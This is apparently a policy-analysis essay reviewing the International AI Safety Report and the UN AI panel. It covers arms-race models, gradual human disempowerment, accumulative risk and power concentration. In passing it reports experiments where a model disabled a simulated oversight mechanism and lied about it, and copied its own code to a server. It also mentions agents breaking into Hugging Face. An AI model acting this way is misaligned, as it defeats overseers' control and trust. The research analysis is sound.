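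On the environment, the panel lists rising energy and water consumption, greenhouse gas emissions, pressure on supplies of critical minerals, and electronic waste. It notes that the damage falls disproportionately on poorer countries, and that people may use AI more as it becomes more efficient, which could cancel out the savings. It does not quantify any of these effects, and includes the environment among the areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report has more on how much water AI uses in its 11 pages on the environment, though those figures are now old.

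The panel has taken little from the January 2025 entry and discusses privacy mainly as a human right. Its chief concerns are that governments and businesses use AI to monitor whole populations, and that AI gives them an incentive to collect more data. It mentions an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities as a basis for assessing effects on human rights. It mentions leaks of memorised data, which were central to the old entry, only in a list of things that are hard to verify about AI agents.

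Copyright is the clearest example of a subject that the 2026 edition dropped and the panel barely covers. The panel mentions legal clarity about copyrighted training data as one of the conditions that attract investment in computing infrastructure. It also asks how copyright law, along with rules on liability, competition and safety, can adapt to models that change weekly. It does not review what developers copy, what creators lose or how courts have ruled.

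The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that this definition leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. If the wording shapes later reports, it could draw attention away from copyright and privacy, where much of the harm starts with a developer's decision about what data to collect. The July report does discuss developers, though. The panel writes that private firms make many of the decisions about training data and safeguards, and Salvaggio approves of a passage that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

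The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose a subject for its first thematic brief that the International AI Safety Report already covers. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's press release of 21 September, introduced the brief, which is about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Around 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The panel had good reason to respond quickly, but the brief overlaps with the work of Bengio's other team instead of filling a gap in it.

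Future briefs may cover more. The UN panel plans briefs on AI and the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. It has also suggested briefs on particular sectors, such as financial markets and the legal system, though the legal brief would be about how courts and lawyers use AI. Its published list does not include privacy or copyright, but the panel may add subjects as they become pressing. Another annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the online introduction to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*.

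## Arms races between companies and between states

No edition of the *International AI Safety Report* has had an entry on race dynamics, meaning competition between firms or states that rewards speed and penalises spending on safety. Every edition discusses these dynamics, but only as something that makes other risks worse.

People use "AI arms race" for at least three things: companies hurrying to release products before their competitors do, governments competing for leadership in AI because they think their economies and security depend on it, and armed forces adopting AI for weapons and command decisions. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a company can rush to release a chatbot that has no military use.

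### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which a race is dangerous even though every team would prefer safety.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and µ. It also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

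A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, there is no disaster and each wins half the time, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team reduces its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to about 60% and its expected payoff to about 0.54, even allowing for the disasters it might cause. The other team's expected payoff drops to about 0.4, which gives it a reason to reduce its safety too.

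The teams keep cutting safety until both reach a level of 0.5, where the added danger from a further cut would cancel out the gain in speed. Each team still wins half the time, but the winner now causes a disaster half the time, so each team's expected payoff has fallen to 0.25. Each team had a reason to cut safety, even though both would have been better off staying at full safety.

The same comparison gives the general formula. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds a danger of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. Gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en). When µ is at least en, teams take full precautions.

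More teams and more enmity therefore make the race more dangerous. A higher µ makes it safer, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. With µ at 1, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
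| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities increased the risk of disaster. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on the size of its lead, so a close race is very dangerous. In their model, with an enmity of 1, a leader only 0.1 ahead of the runner-up chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. This finding concerns information about who is ahead, so it is not an argument against publishing the results of safety tests. Secrecy about capabilities, however, makes it harder for rivals to trust each other.

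These percentages are not forecasts, because the model simplifies real races. It assumes that each added bit of safety slows a team by the same amount and that all teams feel the same enmity. It also leaves out governments, which could punish a team for neglecting safety. The model is useful for showing how racing creates danger and for suggesting ways to reduce it. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do the most about enmity, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

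*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the model to study one such measure, a windfall clause, in which companies promise in advance to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing the race then hurts less, because some of the winner's profits go to causes the losers also value.

Suppose two companies with an enmity of 1 each pledge half their windfall to causes they value as much as their own success. They would then decide how much safety to give up as if their enmity were 0.5. If neither knows its own or the other's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to zero. If they consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, perhaps because they dislike the causes, the chance falls only to 20%.

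Bova and colleagues found that companies gain most from such a clause when competition is most dangerous. They suggested that it should take effect only if every competitor signs. The clause may still be hard to enforce, because the winning company could become powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

### Disagreement about the race framing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players deploy early however large the possible catastrophe, because the winner gains a large advantage and anyone who waits risks coming second. Standard investment theory, by contrast, holds that delaying an irreversible decision becomes more worthwhile as the potential loss grows.

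The shared risk probably explains much of the incentive to race. If a disaster would hit everyone no matter whose system caused it, a player who waits gives up a chance at the prize but is still exposed to the disaster.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in a participant's interest. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those who favour racing tend to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The paper makes three arguments about the dangers of racing. It also argues that people may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

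That last argument matters most for the framing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player takes the other's choice as given. But if a government's crash programme is what persuades its rival to start one, the rival's behaviour isn't fixed, and the government may be choosing between a race and a fair chance of avoiding one. The argument is weaker against a rival that has already decided to race, so the government's choice depends a good deal on what each side knows about the other's plans.

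This objection is compatible with the mathematics of *Racing to the Precipice*. If winning is worth less than people think, losing is not as bad either, and enmity is lower. When two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, an enmity of 0.5 is low enough for both to choose full safety. The disagreement is largely about which row of the table resembles the real world, and the model cannot settle that.

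Another objection is that talk of an AI "race" could encourage one, a worry that Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh raised in 2018. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this worry and mostly write of "competition" instead. It has some force for a report for governments, because if a large international group described a race as an established fact, officials might conclude that their country had to join it. But officials who never read about the danger have less reason to negotiate a way out of it.

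### Commercial haste

The interim edition of May 2024 has the clearest explanation of why AI companies hurry. A leading model costs a great deal to develop but relatively little to serve to each additional customer. Bengio wrote that this can produce a "winner takes all" market, where the company with the best model may capture a large share almost immediately. Companies then have a strong incentive to build the most capable model at any cost.

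An earlier version of the International AI Safety Report listed arms races between companies and between states among the societal risk factors, along with slow regulation, unclear legal liability and the difficulty of tracking how people use AI. Its executive summary also included competitive incentives. The January 2025 version moved the subject to the challenges for risk management.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put competition under "market failures", in the first section of the chapter on risk management. Like the UK officials before the Bletchley summit, they begin with companies' weak incentive to prevent harm to third parties, such as victims of AI-generated sexual images. Competition makes this problem worse because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

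The section on loss of control is more specific about what companies might give up. Bengio and colleagues write that those who deploy AI may face pressure to spend less on safeguards, such as limiting what a system can access, restricting what it may do, and keeping it out of critical settings. The same pressures may affect when companies let AI take part in AI research. The report cites only its own January 2025 edition for the claim that economic incentives and the hope of a lasting advantage influence such decisions.

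The executive summary covers competition less than it did in 2024. It gives "the pace of development" as the source of the pressure to put speed before risk management, and does not mention rivalry between companies. An official who read only the summary might think the speed is inherent in the technology, when much of it comes from companies acting on what they expect their rivals to do.

The 2026 edition contains some evidence, in other passages, about how companies behave under this pressure. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models. Several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, and released the models with additional safeguards.

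These companies evidently spent money on safety despite competition, so competition does not simply cause a race to the bottom. But the precautions they added still allowed them to go ahead with release, as one would expect if delay hurts a company more than added precautions do. Bengio and colleagues also note that there is little evidence on whether companies' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

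### Competition between states

In 2024, Bengio wrote about governments mainly as regulators that want to attract business. Without international coordination, countries might compete for AI companies by keeping their rules lax, as some have arguably done with labour law. In January 2025, he also cited governments' fear of falling behind other countries.

By 2026 the concern had become more strategic. Bengio and colleagues write that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and that safety measures could slow a country's AI development. This trade-off is harder for a government that believes other countries are not taking similar measures.

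These two kinds of competition need different remedies. If countries lower their standards to attract companies, a common minimum standard would help, because companies would have less to gain by moving. If a government fears that a rival will gain a decisive advantage, it will also want to know whether the rival is keeping to any agreement they make. Even a mistaken belief that the rival is cheating could restart the race.

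Enmity is probably also higher between rival states than between companies. A company that comes second can still sell its product, licence someone else's or merge with the winner. A government that expects a hostile country to gain a military advantage has fewer ways to adapt. In the model, higher enmity alone can make a safe race dangerous, so officials may learn little about how states would act from evidence about companies' behaviour.

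The 2026 report's two paragraphs on competition do not develop this further. Later in the same section, Bengio and colleagues list the drawbacks of international coordination, which limits national sovereignty, leaves less room to experiment with different rules, and can involve long negotiations between countries that want different things. They also list the effects of not coordinating, such as companies relocating to avoid strict rules. Both lists are about regulation, and neither covers what happens if countries that distrust each other race to build the most powerful AI.

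The International AI Safety Report devotes a full section, under malicious use, to one part of the rivalry between states, cyber operations. Groups associated with states already use general-purpose AI in these operations, and the report reviews the evidence. The section covers attacks and how to defend against them, but not the competition between states to develop AI.

### Military AI and the report's scope

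In the interim edition, Bengio mentions military uses in a passage on narrow AI, meaning AI that performs one task or a few similar ones. His example is lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, and he notes that they are a very small part of military use of AI. He then excludes "such topics" from the report. The January 2025 edition also excludes autonomous weapons.

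The 2026 edition has no section on military AI, and its footnote on the narrower scope does not mention military uses.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) takes a different approach and treats a military AI arms race as a risk in its own right. It describes several dangers:

- AI could make wars more destructive.
- Armed forces could use AI weapons by accident or lose control of them.
- Malicious groups could take over military AI for their own purposes.
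- AI could take on more of the work of command and control.

It also includes the argument that autonomous weapons could make it easier to start a war, because a government that can attack without risking its own soldiers may face less opposition at home. This could happen even if the technology works as intended, and a weapon that worked perfectly might make a government more willing to fight than one that often failed.

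The distinction between narrow and general-purpose AI makes the exclusion reasonable for many weapons. A drone that recognises tanks does not need a general-purpose model, and arms control experts are better placed to assess it. The distinction is less helpful for command decisions, where a military headquarters might use a general-purpose model to summarise intelligence reports and suggest responses. The model may invent a troop movement, or officers may accept its advice too readily in a crisis. The report covers both kinds of error in civilian life, under reliability and human autonomy.

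In the 2024 interim edition's entry on market concentration, Bengio warned that if several banks relied on the same model, they might all make similar decisions and destabilise markets. He added that comparable risks could arise in defence if systems with similar functions were widely used there. He did not say what might happen if two opposing armies relied on similar systems.

The UN panel cannot fill this gap because its mandate excludes military uses. Some of the evidence is also bound to be secret, so an international team without access to classified material would struggle to find out how armed forces use these models. This is a practical reason for leaving the subject to others.

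### Risk factor or risk

There is a good case for treating races as a risk factor rather than a separate harm. *Racing to the Precipice* treats them this way. In its model, a race ends with one team's success or with a disaster, and competition affects how likely the disaster is.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of losing control of an AI system would be 4% if developers took their time and 10% if they raced. A report that listed a 10% risk from loss of control and a 6% risk from racing would count the same disasters twice. It is clearer to assess loss of control once and explain that racing accounts for more than half of the risk.

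A risk factor can also affect many risks at once. A company in a hurry might skimp on testing whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, on protection against hackers and on checks for unreliable answers. If the report had a separate entry on races, it would have to repeat parts of the sections on those risks or leave readers to look up the consequences there.

This reasoning works well for companies but less well for states, because a race between states could end in a war that no entry on another risk would cover. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of nuclear deterrence, a state might attack first because it fears that AI will expose its submarines. Such an attack might involve no criminal misuse of AI and no malfunction, and it could come before anyone has deployed the technology widely, so the report has no obvious place for it.

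The gap is in the analysis as well as the headings. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe how much experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control, what conditions it would require, where evidence is missing and what might reduce the risk. They give no comparable assessment of escalation between states. The section containing the two paragraphs on competition ends with an update on developments since January 2025, which covers new rules, training costs and wider adoption but not competition.

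The International AI Safety Report gives loss of control about eight pages, even though experts disagree about whether it could happen at all, but it gives escalation no section of its own. Bengio's team could defend this by saying that the evidence on escalation is too thin for a review. Nobody can run an experiment on an AI race between nuclear powers, and the models depend heavily on assumptions that are hard to check. Thin evidence may be a reason to express more doubt about escalation, but it does not explain the missing section, because the team accepts modelling exercises and theoretical analysis as evidence for other risks that depend on future AI.

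A better explanation for the omission is that escalation is studied mostly by specialists in international relations and nuclear strategy, and a report on general-purpose AI has to limit its scope. Still, a section on risk factors like the one in the interim edition could cover part of the subject without adding a new category of risk. It could review how often companies have delayed releases for safety reasons, what governments have done when they believed a rival was ahead, and which assumptions in models of arms races match that record.

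## Gradual loss of human influence

Competition gives companies and governments a reason to use AI instead of people wherever it does the work better or more cheaply. If enough of them did so, people might slowly lose influence over the institutions they live under, even without a war, a coup or an AI system that disobeyed its makers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this loss could become permanent and might even end in human extinction.

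Their paper came out in January 2025, after the evidence cutoff for that month's edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The same six people published a version of it, *Position* (2025), in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year, so the argument was available in time for the 2026 edition.

### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments give people much of what they want, though far from all of it. Kulveit and colleagues offer two explanations. People deliberately steer institutions, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies. Institutions also need people to function. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can neglect them for long without weakening itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and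 that people overlook it because every society so far has had it.

AI could remove much of this need. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do and what the answer means. An AI system that could do both, along with nearly every other kind of mental work, would leave people with far fewer jobs to move into. They would then have less power to make demands, and institutions would have less reason to meet them. *Gradual disempowerment, shell games and flinches*, by one of the paper's authors, similarly says that civilisation serves people mostly because people are useful to it.

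The argument assumes that AI will eventually outperform people at most work at an affordable price, so anyone who doubts that can reject the argument. It doesn't require a sudden jump in what AI can do, or AI systems that seek power. People could lose influence even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

### The economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to paying workers. So the economy is mostly people making things for other people. If AI did the work, consumers would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

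Several pressures favor handing work and decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a competitor that doesn't. Employers must also pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for human workers, but have few such obligations for AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because students and employers who think AI will soon do a job invest less in training for it, which makes the remaining workers easier to replace.

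Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes, one mild and one severe. In the mild one, relative disempowerment, people grow richer through investments or government payments but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the severe one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food or housing because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the transition with a simple model in which wages rise and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages in the next few years would therefore be weak evidence against their argument, which makes it harder to test.

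On culture, they point out that ideas have always needed human minds to spread. An ideology that destroys its followers eventually runs out of them, which has roughly limited how harmful an ideology can become. This limit weakens if AI systems can write, choose and pass on ideas themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the stories entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies now produce the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. Sydney also became famous because people found it fascinating, so the example shows less independence from people than their argument requires.

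The historical evidence is stronger in the case of the state. Kulveit and colleagues draw on research arguing that governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. "Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI profits might come to resemble one. Rulers are also cautious because soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. Automated security forces that always obeyed the government would remove that restraint.

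Even so, the evidence on rentier states is only a partial guide. It suggests governments that never needed to tax their citizens are slow to give them a say. It's less clear that citizens who already have rights, courts and elections would lose them if the government found another source of money.

### Why the three may not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as well as repair it. Voters could elect a government that taxes AI companies, for example, or public opinion could turn against firms that dismiss their staff. But companies that profit from replacing people could also use their money to shape laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

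Restoring people's influence in one area can also weaken it in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The payments cover people's basic needs, but citizens now depend on a government that doesn't need their taxes or labour. If it later cuts the payments, they can't put pressure on it by withholding either. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they read.

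This is the most original part of the argument, and it explains why Kulveit and colleagues don't trust remedies that deal with one institution at a time. Their proposals include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation, and AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests. They admit that limits on AI would sacrifice some of its benefits, so companies would try to evade the limits and countries that adopted them might fall behind. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, and write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

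### Accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another gradual route to catastrophe. Most writing on AI and human extinction concerns what she calls decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI system causes one abrupt disaster. She adds an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

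To illustrate this, she imagines the year 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed much of people's trust in their governments. Criminals routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. Financial markets crash, people riot, and governments are too caught up in crises at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

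The future Kulveit and colleagues describe could look quite different from Kasirzadeh's, with a booming economy and efficient public services in which people have less influence. The two risks would therefore need different warning signs. Shocks that spread further and take longer to repair would point to Kasirzadeh's version, while detecting the other would require tracking who makes decisions, even in good times.

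Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon became global. The pandemic shows how quickly a crisis can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it doesn't show that a collapse would be permanent. The second objection is that nobody can track so many interacting problems. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and proposes monitoring critical thresholds and running simulations. This is a sensible research plan, but until someone carries it out, the hypothesis has little evidence beyond comparisons with other complex systems.

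Her account still poses a problem for any report that sorts risks by cause. In the International AI Safety Report, the cyberattack in her scenario would fall under malicious use and the lost jobs under systemic risks, while surveillance has had no obvious place since the privacy entry was dropped. Officials could read every section without learning how the problems might combine. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". She suggests that specialised bodies each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for dangers to the whole banking system.

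Others treat gradual loss of control as a separate risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as an unintentional risk that involves many AI systems and develops in a non-linear way. It models the risk as a chain of events in which AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and eventually they cannot afford to live. The chain leaves out culture and most of politics, but it implies that much of the work to reduce the risk would have to come after developers release their systems, through how society adopts AI and provides for people's needs.

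### Objections and replies

One objection is that people don't need wages to have influence if they own the machines. Households could hold shares in AI companies, and governments could tax the profits. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, accepts that people would no longer earn wages but argues that the economic part of the case is unconvincing as stated.

In reply, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, pointed to the English aristocracy in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet most of the new wealth went to others. This can happen even while the original owners get richer. If people's investments grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 10%, their wealth doubles in about 15 years but their share of the economy halves.

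The comparison supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, since a person can lose influence and remain comfortable. It is also limited because the people who overtook the aristocrats were human. The result also depends on the gap between the two growth rates, which might be small if ordinary people could invest in the whole economy, including the fastest-growing AI companies. Whether they could depends partly on law and taxation, so the objection has some force. It has less force against the point about governments, because an income that depends on tax policy is secure only if people keep their influence over that policy.

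There is also disagreement over how much well-designed AI would help. The Alignment Forum post regards gradual disempowerment as a distinct threat that relies on "an intermediate level of misalignment", where AI systems are safe enough not to seize power but still fail to look after people's interests properly. Its author thinks this is possible but isn't convinced that it is plausible.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems that follow their instructions are not enough to preserve human influence. A company's AI could help replace the company's staff precisely because it does what the company asks. But their proposal for AI delegates implies that the right kind of AI could help. If every citizen had a trustworthy AI adviser that explained early on how a new law would weaken their position, they might organise in time to oppose it. The advisers would be less useful against pressure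 from abroad, because a country that fully understands the danger may still worry about a rival that ignores it.

A reader commenting on LessWrong's page for *Gradual disempowerment* agreed that society serves people partly because it relies on their work. But the reader thought the process the paper describes was more likely to leave power with a few people, or with AI systems that plainly work against human wishes, than to disempower everyone. This objection changes who would end up in charge, but most people would lose their influence either way.

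Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team more broadly. He considers their scenarios too deterministic, because technology advances and society slides towards disaster with little opposition. Both, he writes, include only feedback loops that make matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, form movements and resist, with different results in different countries. Expectations alone can have large effects, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

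The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, and discuss strikes, protests and revolution. Kasirzadeh mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account governments respond by increasing it. But in both works resistance usually fails, with little explanation of when it would succeed. Labour movements have won concessions from reluctant employers, so anyone who predicts their defeat should explain what has changed.

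Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that workers could strike because employers needed them. They also cite Allan Dafoe's argument that military and economic competition limits what societies can do in the long run, even if each can go its own way for a while. Who is right then depends on how strong that competition is and how soon people act. People have a much better chance of keeping their influence if they act while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička doesn't find this reassuring, because he thinks the conflict over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption, possibly before the most advanced systems exist.

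### From loss of control to human autonomy

The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report distinguished active from passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems undermine people's attempts to oversee them. In the passive form, people lose control because they rely on AI so widely for decisions and other important functions, even though the AI systems don't resist oversight. Gradual disempowerment is closest to the passive form, but it concerns people's work as well as their decisions.

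The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 limits its section on loss of control to the active form. A footnote defines the passive form and adds that the section on human autonomy "partly" discusses similar scenarios. This makes some sense, because nothing has to malfunction in the passive form, so it fits the systemic category better than the malfunctions category.

The autonomy section, however, is mostly about individuals. It defines autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, for which people need values of their own, the freedom to act on them, and the competence to understand their choices. The evidence concerns what happens to a person who uses AI:

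- Three months after the introduction of AI support, clinicians' ability to find tumours without it had dropped by 6%.
- In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants who had to label data were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes if this took extra effort.
- People who wrote with a chatbot's help moved towards the opinions it suggested, in their own views as well as in the text.
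- OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of its weekly users.

Some of this evidence is fairly strong, such as the labelling experiment, which supports a causal claim. A survey of 666 people linked heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking, but it is much less conclusive because participants assessed themselves and people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more.

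The report raises the wider question in four sentences near the end of the section, among the gaps in the evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that weaker decision-making skills could leave people less able to oversee AI in critical sectors. Citing Kasirzadeh, they add that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and write that methods to detect or measure such effects are lacking.

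These sentences describe a process that begins with individual minds and spreads upwards, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on that. A translator could keep all her skills, distrust chatbots and have no interest in an AI companion, and still lose her bargaining power because publishers had stopped hiring translators. The section on labour markets comes closer to this mechanism when it reports that AI may shift earnings from workers to the owners of capital, but it treats this as inequality and doesn't discuss the political effects. Neither section covers the argument that people need to be useful to have a say.

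The report's writers cannot have missed this risk for lack of expertise, because the writing group for the 2026 edition included Kasirzadeh as well as Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The list of members doesn't show which sections the three worked on, what they proposed or whether they agreed with the result.

### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Researchers have begun to measure disempowerment in individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) sorts people's real conversations with a chatbot by subject, and counts those that could disempower the user separately from those in which disempowerment occurs. It finds that the second kind is less common.

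The potential for disempowerment was highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and minimal in software development, which accounted for about 40% of all use. The study also tracks "amplifying factors", conditions that don't amount to disempowerment themselves but may make it more likely. As these became more severe, both potential and actual disempowerment tended to rise substantially. This correlation can help a company decide which conversations to watch, but it doesn't prove that the factors cause disempowerment.

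This kind of research shows that the subject can be measured, and it belongs in a section on individual autonomy. It cannot test the larger argument, and using its results that way might be misleading. A programmer who asks a chatbot to write code has lost little autonomy in that conversation. But if AI is taking over programming, Kulveit and colleagues would regard those same conversations as a sign that employers will soon need fewer programmers. People as a group might be losing influence fastest in the areas where chatbot conversations pose the least risk to the individual user.

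Kulveit and colleagues propose their own measures for society as a whole but have no results yet. They acknowledge that researchers lack an outside reference point for judging how well an economy or a state serves people. The table lists some of their proposals and a difficulty each would face.

| Part of society | Proposed measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital | It would also rise in a prosperous economy that people still controlled |
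| Economy | Share of major company decisions that AI systems make | Managers may sign decisions that they no longer examine |
| Culture | Share of popular content that people create | People may write the content while AI systems decide who sees it |
| Culture | How common and how deep relationships with AI are | Some of these relationships may help people |
| State | Complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can understand it | Laws were complicated long before AI |
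| State | AI's role in courts, policymaking and security | A minor role in a crucial decision may matter more than a large role in routine ones |

Imperfect measures can still be useful despite these difficulties. Economists, for example, learn from how imperfect measures of inflation and unemployment change over time. A harder problem, which Kulveit and colleagues list as an open question, is how to tell AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence. A minister who consults an AI system before every decision might be governing better than before or might have stopped governing, and counting the consultations would not show which.

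### Whether "speculative" justifies four sentences

"Highly speculative" is a fair description, because no society has yet stopped needing human work and the numbers people attach to the risk are personal guesses. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. His estimate shows how worried he is, but it gives scientific reviewers little to assess.

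The same description applied to much of the case for active loss of control when the 2026 edition came out. Bengio and colleagues gave the subject eight pages, though they call the scenarios "hypothesised" and write that current systems lack the abilities those scenarios would require. The evidence came largely from laboratories. In one experiment, a model that researchers had told to reach its goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. In another, a model copied what it took to be its own code to a new server. These results are far from a world that has lost control of its AI, and Bengio and colleagues relied on theory to connect the two.

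There are good reasons to give the active form more space. Researchers can test each new model for deception or self-copying, so an annual review will have new results to report. They have no comparable test for whether a government still depends on its taxpayers. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, after the report came out in February, added an incident outside the laboratory to the evidence on the active form.

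But the passive form also has some evidence behind it. Automation bias is well documented, economists have long measured labour's share of income, and political scientists have studied states that don't depend on their citizens' taxes. As with the active form, it is less certain whether these factors would together lead to the catastrophe. The report's narrower scope doesn't explain why it treats the two forms differently, because gradual disempowerment depends on AI that outperforms people at most work and so is clearly connected to frontier AI.

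Kulveit and colleagues also warn that society might lose the means to correct its course before it recognises the problem. If they are right, waiting for conclusive evidence would be especially dangerous, which makes this a clear case of the evidence dilemma. Their warning is not conclusive by itself, since anyone can claim that a danger will become irreversible, but it is a reason to look for early signs. The International AI Safety Report could have explained the argument, the main objections and the measures that might test it in two or three pages, expressing as much doubt as its writers thought proper.

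The footnote refers officials interested in passive loss of control to the autonomy section. The remedies there include AI literacy lessons and "reliance drills", in which an employer tests whether staff depend too heavily on AI. Either might help a doctor who has come to trust a diagnostic tool too much, but they would do little for citizens who lose influence because their government no longer needs their taxes.

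## Concentration of power

Power concentration means that a small group gains political, military or economic power that others can no longer check. The group might be a president and a few generals, or the executives of one AI company. This is different from most people losing influence without anyone in particular gaining it, which may happen when institutions gradually stop needing people.

### Market share, dependence and power

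Power concentration, market concentration and dependence on one supplier can each occur without the others. Market concentration means that a few firms hold most of the supply of AI models, chips or computing power. Dependence on one supplier creates a single point of failure, because a fault in the supplier's product can spread to everyone who relies on it.

In a hypothetical country, three companies sell nearly all AI models. Every hospital has contracts with two of them and can switch between them in minutes, and the courts can fine or break up all three. The market is highly concentrated, but a fault at one company would do little damage, and no company is above the law.

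In another country, fifty small companies compete, but every hospital has chosen the same one to run its emergency department. One bad update could close all of these departments, although the supplier has only forty employees and no political influence.

A president could buy AI systems for the army and police from many competing suppliers, any of which he could easily replace, and make them all train their systems to obey him personally. Parliament and the courts could not stop him then, and more competition or a backup supplier would not help.

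One of these conditions can lead to another. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, illustrates this with a fictional company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

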